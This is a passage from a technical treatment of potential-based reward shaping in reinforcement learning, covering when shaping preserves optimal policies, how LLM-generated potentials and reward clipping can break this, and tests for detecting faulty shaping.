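Such losses are possible. Suppose an agent chooses between two endless routines that earn task rewards of 0.019 and 0 per step. Errors of −0.01 for the better routine and +0.01 for the other change these rewards to 0.009 and 0.01, so the agent picks the worse routine and earns a return 1.9 lower than it could have. Errors have less time to accumulate in short episodes, so the bound falls from 2 to about 0.36 if no episode can last longer than 20 steps.

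Only a difference between a state's score on arrival and its score on departure contributes to the error e. If both scores are wrong by 0.5, the mistake cancels, so e does not measure how badly Φ describes a state.

### The 1% threshold for malformed scores

Hounwanou and colleagues warn that shaping is no longer "strictly potential-based" if more than about 1% of the language model's scores are malformed or out of range. They do not derive this threshold, and it does not appear in the theorem. The effect of bad scores depends on how the program handles them.

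Their program clips scores to the range from 0 to 1. A clipped score is still a valid potential if the program uses the same value when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. Replacing an unreadable answer with 0 is also valid if the program stores that 0 and subtracts it later. The rewards would telescope exactly even if every answer were unreadable, though the potential would then be useless.

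Fresh queries with a default of 0 also preserve the optimal policy on average, at any failure rate, as long as arrival and departure use the same prompt. The scoring prompt of Hounwanou and colleagues contains only the subgoal and a description of the state, so the chance of a malformed answer depends only on those. (The fault in how their method handles changes of subgoal remains.)

Conversely, a failure rate of 1% can be harmful if the failures are one-sided. Suppose the departure prompt includes a longer transcript, and 1% of departure scores fail and become 0, while no arrival scores fail. An agent that keeps moving between states with a potential of 1 then gains an average of 0.01 per step. With γ = 0.99, this adds up to about 1 over a long episode, as much as a typical reward for success.

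Skipping the whole shaping reward after a malformed answer is riskier than using a default. If failures are more common in some states than in others, skipping in effect weights the shaping reward differently in each state, which can let the agent gain reward by looping endlessly. A cache avoids these problems if it keeps the first score for each combination of subgoal and state description, including any default, because later queries then return the same number and the potential is fixed.

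## How a valid potential can still change what is learned

A potential can meet every condition of the theorem and still leave the agent with a worse policy than it would have learned without shaping. The theorem concerns optimal policies, and training usually stops before the agent reaches one. Hounwanou and colleagues point out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Bahrpeyma distinguishes objective safety (shaping leaves the optimum unchanged) from optimisation stability (learning still works). The difference form guarantees only the first. The harm may be mild, as when agents still learned to open a door even though every label used to build their potential was wrong, but a bad potential can also stop learning altogether.

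### A potential as a starting value

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how a fixed potential affects a tabular learner. It compares two Q-learners that go through the same steps. One receives the task reward plus the shaping reward and starts its table at Q₀. The other receives only the task reward and starts at Q₀ + Φ. Every update then changes both tables by the same amount.

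In the four-state task, let γ = 0.9, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Q₀ = 0, and let both learners step from A to B. The first receives a shaping reward of 0.45 and its stored value for B is 0, so its estimate for the step moves towards 0.45. The second receives no reward, but its stored value for B is already 0.5, so its estimate moves towards 0.9 × 0.5, which is also 0.45. When they step back to A, the first receives a shaping reward of −0.5, while the second lowers a stored value that was 0.5 too high.

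The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The learners therefore behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. They include the greedy rule, ε-greedy (usually the best action, sometimes a random one) and Boltzmann selection, which gives better actions higher probabilities. A rule that picked actions in proportion to their values would break the equivalence. It would choose between values of 1 and 2 with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, but between 11 and 12 almost evenly. (*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) extends this requirement to all proofs about potential-based shaping, but the 1999 theorem doesn't depend on how the agent picks actions while it learns.)

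A potential therefore has the same side effects as a starting value. Wiewiora notes that the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if Q-values start too low, but grows only polynomially if they start too high and the environment is deterministic.

With neural networks, shaping with Φ may not be equivalent to initializing the Q-values to Φ. Unlike an update to a table, which changes only one entry, an update to a network changes its output in many states. A network initialized to Φ can therefore lose Φ in states the agent has not yet visited, whereas a shaping reward continues to provide it throughout training. The shaped network also has to fit Q − Φ instead of Q, which may be easier or harder.

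For actor-critic methods, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show that shaping disappears from the actor's learning signal once the critic has learned V − Φ exactly:

r + F + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s') − V(s)

A valid potential can then help or harm such a learner only while its critic is still wrong.

### Shifting and scaling the potential

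Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, show that with the ideal potential, V, optimal actions have an expected shaped reward of 0 and all others have a negative one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that even this potential needs suitable starting Q-values. On a 25 × 25 grid, a Q-learner with Φ = V failed to learn the route within 100,000 steps if its Q-values started at −1 or 1. When they start at −1, a wrong action can look better than the untried ones, so the agent repeats it. When they start at 1, even the right action turns out worse than its initial estimate, so the agent has to try everything, often several times. The agent learned quickly when Q-values started at 0, and slightly pessimistic starting values gave steadier results.

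Their derivation looks at the first update. If all Q-values start at Q₀ and an ordinary step has task reward r, the update raises an action's value only if

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

Ideally, this would hold for steps to more promising states and fail for all others. To remove the influence of r and Q₀, Müller and Kudenko add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. This adds b to the reward for each ordinary step, and they choose

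b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

The condition then becomes γΦ(s') − Φ(s) > 0.

Suppose γ = 0.95, each step has a reward of −1, and Q₀ = 0. Then b = 1, and the potentials fall by 20. This shift cancels the −1 on ordinary steps, but it also adds 20 to the reward for every ending, which makes every ending look attractive at first, as the earlier shift of −5 did.

Both effects appeared in Müller and Kudenko's grid-world tests, which used starting values of −1, 0 and 1. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, only the runs with the matching b learned the best route within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 per step, again only the matching b led to the best route, but its runs learned it either very quickly or not at all. Episodes stopped after 250 steps, and the potential was zero at that point too, so the agent received the extra 20 in whichever state it occupied when time ran out. In some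 runs, the agent kept going back to that state.

They also tested DQN, a Q-learner that uses a neural network, with γ = 0.99 and ten runs per setting. Its starting values were close to 0, so b should roughly cancel the reward per step.

| Task | Reward per step | Potential rewards | Predicted b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | +1 | An upright pole | About −1 | Values of 0 or less beat no shaping; with values above 0, episodes ended almost at once |
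| Mountain Car | −1 | Speed | About 1 | Only 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1 did best |

In Cart Pole, b = 1 lowers the potentials by 100, so letting the pole fall earns about 101. Balancing it indefinitely is still the best policy, earning about 200. But an untrained network doesn't predict that 200, and the 101 is available immediately.

The scale of the potential matters too. If the goal is worth 1, other rewards are 0 and Q₀ = 0, then by the same reasoning potentials must lie between 0 and 1. With a potential of 2 next to the goal, the agent would receive a shaped reward of 1 − 2 = −1 when it first reached the goal, which would make it less likely to go there again. For this reason, Müller and Kudenko capped the learned potential in VLM-PBRS at 0.9.

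A potential that changes smoothly has a further limit. When Φ(s) is positive, an improvement of δ earns a positive shaping reward only if

δ > Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

Suppose a progress score rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps, and γ = 0.99. Each step improves the score by 0.001, so once the score passes about 0.1, every correct step earns a negative shaping reward. With negative potentials, small steps backwards earn positive shaping rewards. (According to the 2025 paper's text, this problem occurs where potentials are closest to zero, but its formulas imply that it occurs where they are furthest from zero.) Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to use 32 to the power of the score as the potential. The smallest improvement that earns a positive shaping reward is then the same in every state, but for γ = 0.99 it is about 0.003, so steps of 0.001 would still be too small.

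### More deaths with the same optimum

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such side effects in 160 training runs with PPO. In one of their two tasks, the agent had to find the only gap in a line of lava on a 9 × 9 grid, seeing only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, measured either in a straight line or along the shortest path around obstacles, and scaled to −1 at the start. The terminal potential was zero. The table gives averages over ten runs. Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps.

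| Potential | Final success, 7 × 7 | Early deaths, 7 × 7 | Final success, 5 × 5 | Early deaths, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% | 71% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% | 71% | 58.2% |
| Shortest path | 93% | 28.9% | 89% | 43.0% |

The extra deaths occur because valid shaping sets the potential to zero when an episode ends, even if it ends in death. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards total 1 whether the agent dies or succeeds, so lava is never the best choice. The agent has to learn this by dying, which would be a serious drawback on a physical robot.

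The shortest-path potential sped up learning because it led agents through the gap. The straight-line potential had no reliable effect on learning speed in this task.

### Teaching a humanoid robot to run

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared bonuses and potentials on a simulated humanoid robot. The basic reward covered running speed, turning, effort and falls. Three extra scores favoured an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. The researchers added these scores to the reward either directly as bonuses or as potential differences, and trained each version ten times.

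The differences made learning only slightly faster and final rewards only slightly higher. They reduced the variance between runs more clearly, to 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the bonuses and 2.025 for the basic reward alone.

The main benefit of using differences was easier tuning. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each score from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With large weights, the bonuses made the robot pursue the scores at the expense of running. The upright score did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Results were much more consistent with differences. The robot was also freer to depart from the suggested height, and ran at an average of 0.639 metres, compared with 0.596 with bonuses.

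These shaping rewards were not strictly valid. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potential made training unstable, so they used γ = 1 in the shaping reward and 0.99 in PPO. This leaves a bonus of 1% of each weighted score per step. Even at ten times the tuned weight, it is at most a tenth of the ordinary bonus, which helps explain why the weights mattered so little. The study supports using differences in practice, but it also found that slightly violating the theorem's condition made learning easier.

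### Normalising and clipping the combined reward

Many training programs rescale rewards before the learner uses them. Dividing R + F by a fixed positive number preserves the optimal policy and the ratio of task reward to shaping reward. It can still change learning a great deal, because the network's starting values are not rescaled with the rewards. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that reward scaling more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated walking and hopping tasks.

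If the program divides the combined reward by its spread, a large potential can shrink the task reward so much that errors in the value estimates easily hide it. For example, if reaching the goal earns 1 and the shaping rewards typically vary by 10, dividing by 10 leaves the goal worth only 0.1. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) adds that dividing by the standard deviation of rewards ignores constant offsets. With γ = 0.99, raising all non-terminal potentials by 100 lowers the reward by 1 on every step that doesn't end the episode. The spread of those rewards stays the same, but the returns fall by 100.

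Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately, and perhaps normalising them separately. Dividing each by its own fixed number preserves the optimal policy, because it only rescales the potential. But programs often update the divisor during training. If the shaping divisor changes within an episode, the shaping rewards no longer cancel exactly and leave a small remainder, as they do when the shaping weight fades.

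Some programs also subtract the average reward, which shifts every reward by a constant. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) shows that this shift has no effect on policy-gradient training when returns are normalised and episodes have a fixed length. If the agent can end an episode early, the shift can change which policy is optimal.

Clipping the combined reward is riskier. In the four-state task, let Φ(A) = 3. Finishing earns 1 − 3 = −2 and quitting earns −3. If the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1, both earn −1, so the agent can no longer tell success from failure. Clipping can also reward the agent for going in loops. Suppose a loop passes through potentials of 0, 1 and 2 before dropping back to 0. Ignoring discounting, the two rises earn 1 each and the drop loses 2, but clipping reduces that loss to 1, so each lap gains 1.

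*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar problem that occurs without shaping. If every non-zero reward is larger than 1, reward clipping makes the agent maximise how often it gets rewards instead of their total. Clipping remains common because it keeps updates to a similar size across tasks.

| Operation | Does it preserve the optimal policies of a validly shaped task? |
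|---|---|
| Multiply R + F by a fixed positive number | Yes |
| Multiply F alone by a fixed number | Yes |
| Divide by a running estimate of the spread | Yes while the estimate is fixed; changes within an episode leave a remainder |
| Add a constant to every reward | Yes if episodes never end or all have the same length; otherwise not assured |
| Clip Φ before taking the difference | Yes |
| Clip F or R + F | Not assured |

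### Telling a moved optimum from stuck learning

Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw two similar failures in their runs. When they gave agents a bonus for straight-line progress, with negative values clipped to zero, all 20 agents failed to learn and moved in loops. When they used the valid shortest-path potential with a 5 × 5 view, in a task with a wall in place of the lava, three of ten agents also moved in loops and never learned. All ten agents without shaping learned that task.

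With the clipped bonus, moving back and forth between two squares can earn a discounted shaped return of about 2.0, compared with roughly 1.8 for going straight to the goal, so looping can be the better policy. With the valid potential, going straight to the goal still earns about 1.8, but looping until time runs out earns just under 1. The three agents were therefore stuck on a policy that was worse even by the reward they trained on.

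Training logs often show undiscounted totals, which can make failed episodes look better rewarded than successful ones. In the three failed runs, episodes that ran out of time totalled 2.51 to 2.77, and successful ones 2.11 to 2.14. A negative potential adds a small positive reward at every step, and without discounting this builds up over 324 steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether this caused the loops by adding 1 to the potential, which makes the added reward negative. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the cause remains unclear. The critic may have been unable to learn V − Φ from such a small view, or reward normalisation may have interfered. The difference from unshaped learning could also be due to chance (p = 0.22).

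A designer can make the same comparison with any policy known to be good, whether from a demonstration, a hand-written controller or a successful run. Both policies should start from the same states, and the returns should use the agent's discount factor. If the trained policy has lower task and shaped returns than the known good policy, the agent has not found the best policy for its training reward. A different shift, more exploration or longer training may help, although the shaping could also have changed the optimal policy. If the trained policy has a lower task return but a reliably higher shaped return, the shaping has reversed the ranking of the two policies, which a valid potential cannot do.

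A bad final policy alone does not show which of these cases occurred, because agents in the lava task failed in about a quarter of the final test episodes even without shaping. The humanoid robot learned to run well with mismatched discount factors, so a good final policy does not prove that the guarantee held.

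## Checks for whether shaping is still potential-based

It is hard to tell from a trained agent's behaviour whether the guarantee held, so a designer has to test the shaping rewards directly. The quickest tests need only a few recorded episodes, and the designer should do them before any long training run.

### The telescoping test

Record some complete episodes and calculate for each one

shaped return − task return + Φ(start)

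An episode's shaped and unshaped returns are both computed with the agent's discount factor. The shaped return minus the unshaped return is the discounted sum of the shaping rewards. If the potentials telescope and the terminal potential is zero, this sum equals −Φ(start), so adding Φ(start) should give zero, apart from rounding.

The table applies the test to two paths through the four-state task, with γ = 0.9, Φ(B) = 0.5, and Φ = 0 for all other states unless stated otherwise.

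| Shaping reward | Path A, B, A, G | Path A, G |
|---|---|---|
| Difference form | 0 | 0 |
| Raw score paid as a bonus | 0.5 | 0 |
| Negative differences clipped to zero | 0.45 | 0 |
| Undiscounted difference | 0.05 | 0 |
| Difference form with a potential of 0.5 at G | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The direct path misses three of the four faults because it never visits B. Episodes from a competent agent have the same weakness, so the recordings should also include random behaviour, backtracking and failures from many start states.

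The test can miss a fault if it uses the wrong discount factor or the wrong rewards. The discount factor must come from the learner's settings, not from the reward function. If the shaping reward uses 0.99 and the learner uses 0.8, a test that also uses 0.99 will give zero despite the mismatch. The rewards must be the ones the learner trains on, after any clipping or recalculation in the replay buffer. If a training cut-off stops the episode and the learner bootstraps, the last state should keep its potential, so the tester has to subtract γⁿΦ(sₙ) from the result.

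A nonzero result may be harmless. If the program doesn't subtract Φ(start) on the first step, every path from that start has a remainder of Φ(start). No action can change this remainder, so the ranking of policies stays the same. It is therefore more useful to look for remainders that differ between paths from the same start. These show that the theorem no longer applies, but the optimal policy may still be unchanged. ADOPS, for example, fails the test by design and relies on a different proof.

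### Varying the first action

A potential that depends on the action can pass the test if every recording from a given state begins with the same action. The designer should therefore reset the agent to the same state and history before trying each action.

Suppose the potential is 0.5 for finishing from A and 0 for every other action. Under look-ahead advice, the shaping rewards total −0.5 if the agent finishes at once, and 0 if it quits or visits B first. These unequal totals reveal the fault. The tester must add the same number to every total, because adding the potential of the chosen action would make every total zero and hide the fault. The totals are also unequal in a program that adds the potential back when it ranks actions, so the designer has to test that program's ranking instead.

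The comparison must also cover later training steps. The faulty proof for DPBA covered only the first step, when every potential was still zero.

Even with these additions, the test cannot detect when the potential uses information the learner lacks, as in the earlier flag example. The designer can check for this by listing every input to the potential and confirming that the learner receives the same information.

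### Solving a small version exactly

In a task with a few hundred states, the designer can calculate the optimal policy instead of training an agent. Value iteration starts with every state's value at zero. It repeatedly replaces each value with the best available sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state, and stops when the values hardly change. The designer runs it with and without shaping and compares the best actions in every state.

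The test result depends on which potentials are used. Each fault in the next table changes the best action in A under one potential but not under another.

| Fault in the four-state task | Potential that hides it | Potential that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score paid as a bonus | 0.1 in B | 0.5 in B |
| Undiscounted difference | 0.5 in B | 5 in B |
| Nonzero terminal potential | 0.5 at G, 0 at X | −2 at both G and X |
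| Potential depends on the action | 0.1 for finishing | 0.5 for finishing |

A useful set of test potentials includes large values, negative values, and high values at bad terminal states and at states where the agent can wait.

Comparing Q-values makes the check less dependent on the choice of potential. With valid shaping, Q'(s,a) equals Q(s,a) − Φ(s) for every action. If the shaping term uses the undiscounted difference and Φ(B) = 0.5, finishing is still the best action, but the Q-value for stepping to B is 0.86 instead of 0.81. The same comparison detects every fault in the middle column.

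The small task also has to contain the features that could cause trouble. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used value iteration to check reward functions that 30 people with reinforcement learning experience wrote for a small grid world. The agent had to eat as often as possible, but could eat only when it was not thirsty. A reward function passed if its optimal policy did as well on the real task as the optimal policy for the plain task reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions passed. With food and water in opposite corners, 47% did. In one failure, the trip to the food was so long that the agent earned more reward by staying at the water, hungry.

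### Why published checks missed errors

Before trying bad advice, Behboudian and colleagues repeated the two original DPBA experiments with good advice and again found that agents learned faster than without advice. This replication could not expose the error because, like the original experiments, it tested only good advice.

Hounwanou and colleagues published 26 unit tests with their code, including a numerical check of their theorem on a two-state task, and also ran the three-state check described earlier. The telescoping test would have revealed the terminal fault in the three-state check, because it gives a leftover of 0.81 instead of zero when Φ = 1. It would have missed the subgoal fault, even on recordings from their training pilot, where no agent reached a second subgoal.

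A designer can test whether the checks catch errors by adding faults to the shaping code one at a time: deleting γ, skipping the subtraction of the current state's potential, leaving a nonzero potential on the terminal state, or using the old subgoal after it has changed. If a check still passes, it cannot detect that fault and should be rerun with a different potential, path or task.

Bahrpeyma observes that nobody routinely audits invariance claims, and that a correct proof does not show that a program meets the proof's assumptions. A reader can start by comparing the code that calculates the shaping reward with the formula in the proof, especially where an episode ends or the subgoal changes.

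### Searching for profitable loops and early endings

Generated reward code often has no explicit potential to add back, so the telescoping test can't be used. The designer can instead set the task reward to zero and look for the policies that earn the most and the least from shaping alone. If the shaping is valid, all policies from a given start state earn the same return, −Φ(start).

In the four-state task, the gap between the most and the least is 2.63 for the raw score and 0.26 for the undiscounted difference. By the same reasoning as the earlier bound for bonuses, a policy that is optimal with shaping can fall short of the best task return by at most this gap. The undiscounted difference can therefore reduce the task return from A by at most 0.26.

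In a large task, the designer can train one agent to maximise the shaping reward and another to minimise it. If their returns from the same start clearly differ, the shaping is not potential-based. Similar returns are inconclusive, because the agents may have failed to find a loop that would make their returns differ.

Simply looking for loops with a positive total would raise false alarms, because valid shaping with negative potentials also produces them.

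A designer can check early endings by forcing the agent to crash, quit and succeed in separate episodes, and confirming that the last shaping reward in each is −Φ of the state before the ending. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) describes a broader test that doesn't require a potential. The test takes two trajectories that people would clearly rank the same way and checks whether the reward function ranks them that way too. One comparison was between a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Seven of nine published reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

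They suggest a similar test for when an agent has learned something odd. The designer changes the agent's trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then compares the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Neither test shows whether the loophole comes from the shaping or the task reward, so the designer has to calculate the return from each separately.

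### Freezing the potential

If the potential changes during training, the designer can help locate a fault by taking the final potential from a finished run, holding it fixed and training a new agent from scratch. If the original agent went in circles and the new one does not, updates to the potential are a likely cause. They may have changed a state's potential between the agent's arrival and departure, mixed old and new values in the replay buffer, or made learning unstable.

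Using the final potential matters because one frozen early in training may be poor. The comparison cannot reveal faults that also occur with a fixed potential, such as a nonzero potential at the end of an episode.

Bahrpeyma recommends freezing the potential for another reason. If a learned potential beats no shaping, the gain may come from its content rather than its updates. Comparing it with a frozen version and with the best available fixed potential helps separate the two.

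### Logging the two rewards separately

During training, the program should record the task return and the discounted sum of shaping rewards separately. For a fixed potential and a single start state, the shaping sum should stay at −Φ(start). If it rises as the agent learns, the agent has learned to collect more shaping reward. This check applies the telescoping test to every episode.

Without a guarantee, the designer can check whether agents earn a high training reward but perform the task poorly, as Wang and colleagues did, provided that the measure of performance does not depend on the shaping. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counted such cases among reward functions for 20 tasks in which a robot hand manipulates objects. Agents earned high rewards while failing the task with 10.4% of the reward functions from Eureka and 4.7% of those from another system, URDP. More often, agents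 learned almost nothing, which happened with 21.2% of the reward functions from Eureka and 12.6% of those from URDP. Checking only for exploitable rewards would miss these failures.

### Judging the policy on the task

The evaluation should compare the final policy with one trained without shaping, scoring both on task return alone. Each method needs several training runs because chance variation between runs can hide a modest difference. If the unshaped agent reliably does better, shaping has harmed learning, although it may not have changed the optimal policy.

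On hard tasks, this comparison with an unshaped agent is too easy to pass, because the unshaped agent may never find the reward. Starting episodes closer to the goal makes the reward easier to find. If the shaped agent does worse than the unshaped one on this easier version, the designer should return to the exact tests.

Task return also cannot reveal a fault in the task reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that use language models to write and revise reward functions, gives an example from a humanoid walking and crawling benchmark. Of 67 trained policies, nine scored above 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. Policy-invariant shaping would preserve this flaw in the benchmark's reward.

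### Fading shaping out

Finally, the program can reduce the weight on the shaping reward to zero well before training ends. Knox and colleagues point out that policy invariance returns once temporary shaping stops. For driving, they suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, so that the agent does not learn early on that refusing to drive is safest.

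The last phase also works as a check. If task return rises after shaping ends, the shaping may have been keeping the agent from a higher return, though longer training could also explain the rise. Training a second agent with the shaping left on helps separate these causes.

As with PIES, the agent has to keep exploring in this phase to undo the effects of a faulty bonus. A fall in task return doesn't prove that the shaping was valid or useful, because the sudden change in reward can also lower return by disrupting the value estimates.

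### Measures that ignore potential shaping

Researchers have also developed ways to compare two reward functions without training an agent. The best known is EPIC, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping:

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[ γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S') ]

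S and S' are independent random states from the same distribution, A is a random action, and E averages over all three. If R has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the potential terms cancel and C is zero.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it to the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). Identical forms are at distance 0, uncorrelated forms at about 0.71, and opposite forms at 1.

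A designer can test a shaping reward F by measuring the EPIC distance between the task reward R and R + F, which should be zero if F is potential-based. Canonicalizing F alone is often more informative. If F is the raw score Φ(s'), the result is Φ(s') minus the average potential. If F is the undiscounted difference Φ(s') − Φ(s), the result is (1 − γ) times that amount. For γ < 1, neither result is zero unless the potential is constant.

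EPIC does not check the terminal condition. For example, adding a constant to every reward does not change the EPIC distance, but it can change the optimal policy in a task that ends.

EPIC's random pairs of states include moves that are impossible in the task, such as a robot arm jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward may be inaccurate on such moves because its training data contained nothing like them. It instead uses a model of the environment to keep the comparison closer to realistic moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where samples cover only a few of the possible moves.

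*STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound, which means that a small distance between two rewards does not guarantee a small loss of return. These measures are therefore better for checking whether a distance is zero than for ranking faulty rewards.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured EPIC distances between rewards written by language models and the benchmarks' own rewards. On ten Meta-World tasks, the average distance was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But the distance had almost no correlation with agents' performance (−0.08 on these tasks and 0.08 on four other simulated control tasks). The sampled transitions came from competent policies, so the distances also could not reveal loops that only a bad policy would enter.

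Another approach is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025). It compares a person's ranking of whole trajectories with the ranking by discounted return, and runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Potential-based shaping does not affect it as long as the trajectories share the same distribution of start states.

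The coefficient can also compare task return with shaped return, which needs no human ranking. In the four-state task, the paths of finishing, visiting B before finishing, and quitting have task returns of 1, 0.81 and 0. Shaping with the raw score gives returns of 1, 1.31 and 0, which reverses one of the three pairs, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The undiscounted difference gives 1, 0.86 and 0, which keeps the order, so the coefficient is 1 and does not reveal the fault.

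In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, access to the coefficient made them 41% more successful at choosing reward functions that produced good policies. The study used the same food-and-water task as Booth and colleagues, so it provides little evidence about complex learned rewards.

### Tools for generated reward code

Systems that write reward code usually check that it runs, and some also test how it ranks behaviour. CARD (2025), one of 14 methods covered by *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, stores trajectories from earlier training rounds. Before training on a new reward function, it checks whether the function scores successful stored trajectories higher than failed ones. A system for the racing game Gran Turismo selects the candidate reward functions that agree best with earlier preferences between trajectories.

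These screens save computing time and can catch a reward that scores a known failure above the intended behaviour. But they cannot penalise a loop that no earlier agent has found, and they do not check whether the shaping term is a difference of potentials. Bahrpeyma lists automatic checks for potential-based structure, correct handling of episode endings and profitable loops as an open research problem.

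A simpler option is to let the language model write only the potential, while fixed code calculates the difference and sets the terminal potential to zero. The designer then has to test that code only once, but still has to check that each new potential uses only the current state, or history that the learner can also observe.

### What surveys of practice found

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and found reward shaping in 13. Typical examples were rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. They studied ten publications in detail, often by writing to the researchers, and found that eight used shaping. None of the eight explicitly separated the shaping reward from the task reward or discussed policy invariance.

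Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Readers of the other nine would have needed more information to run the telescoping test. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards apart from the eight manual checks that Knox and colleagues propose, and it describes some of those checks as impractical in complex traffic.

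Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, of whom 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. In their separate study with 30 participants, 97% added shaping even though the available algorithms could learn the task without it. Most (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Adding a learned score to the reward as a bonus repeats the mistake of rewarding good states without considering how those rewards accumulate.

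They also tested 5,196 reward functions with a simple Q-learner and ranked them by task performance. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. A reward function that works well in one training setup may therefore do badly in another, even on the same task.

Both studies looked at hand-written rewards, in driving research and in one small grid world, so their percentages do not measure how often automatically constructed potentials fail.
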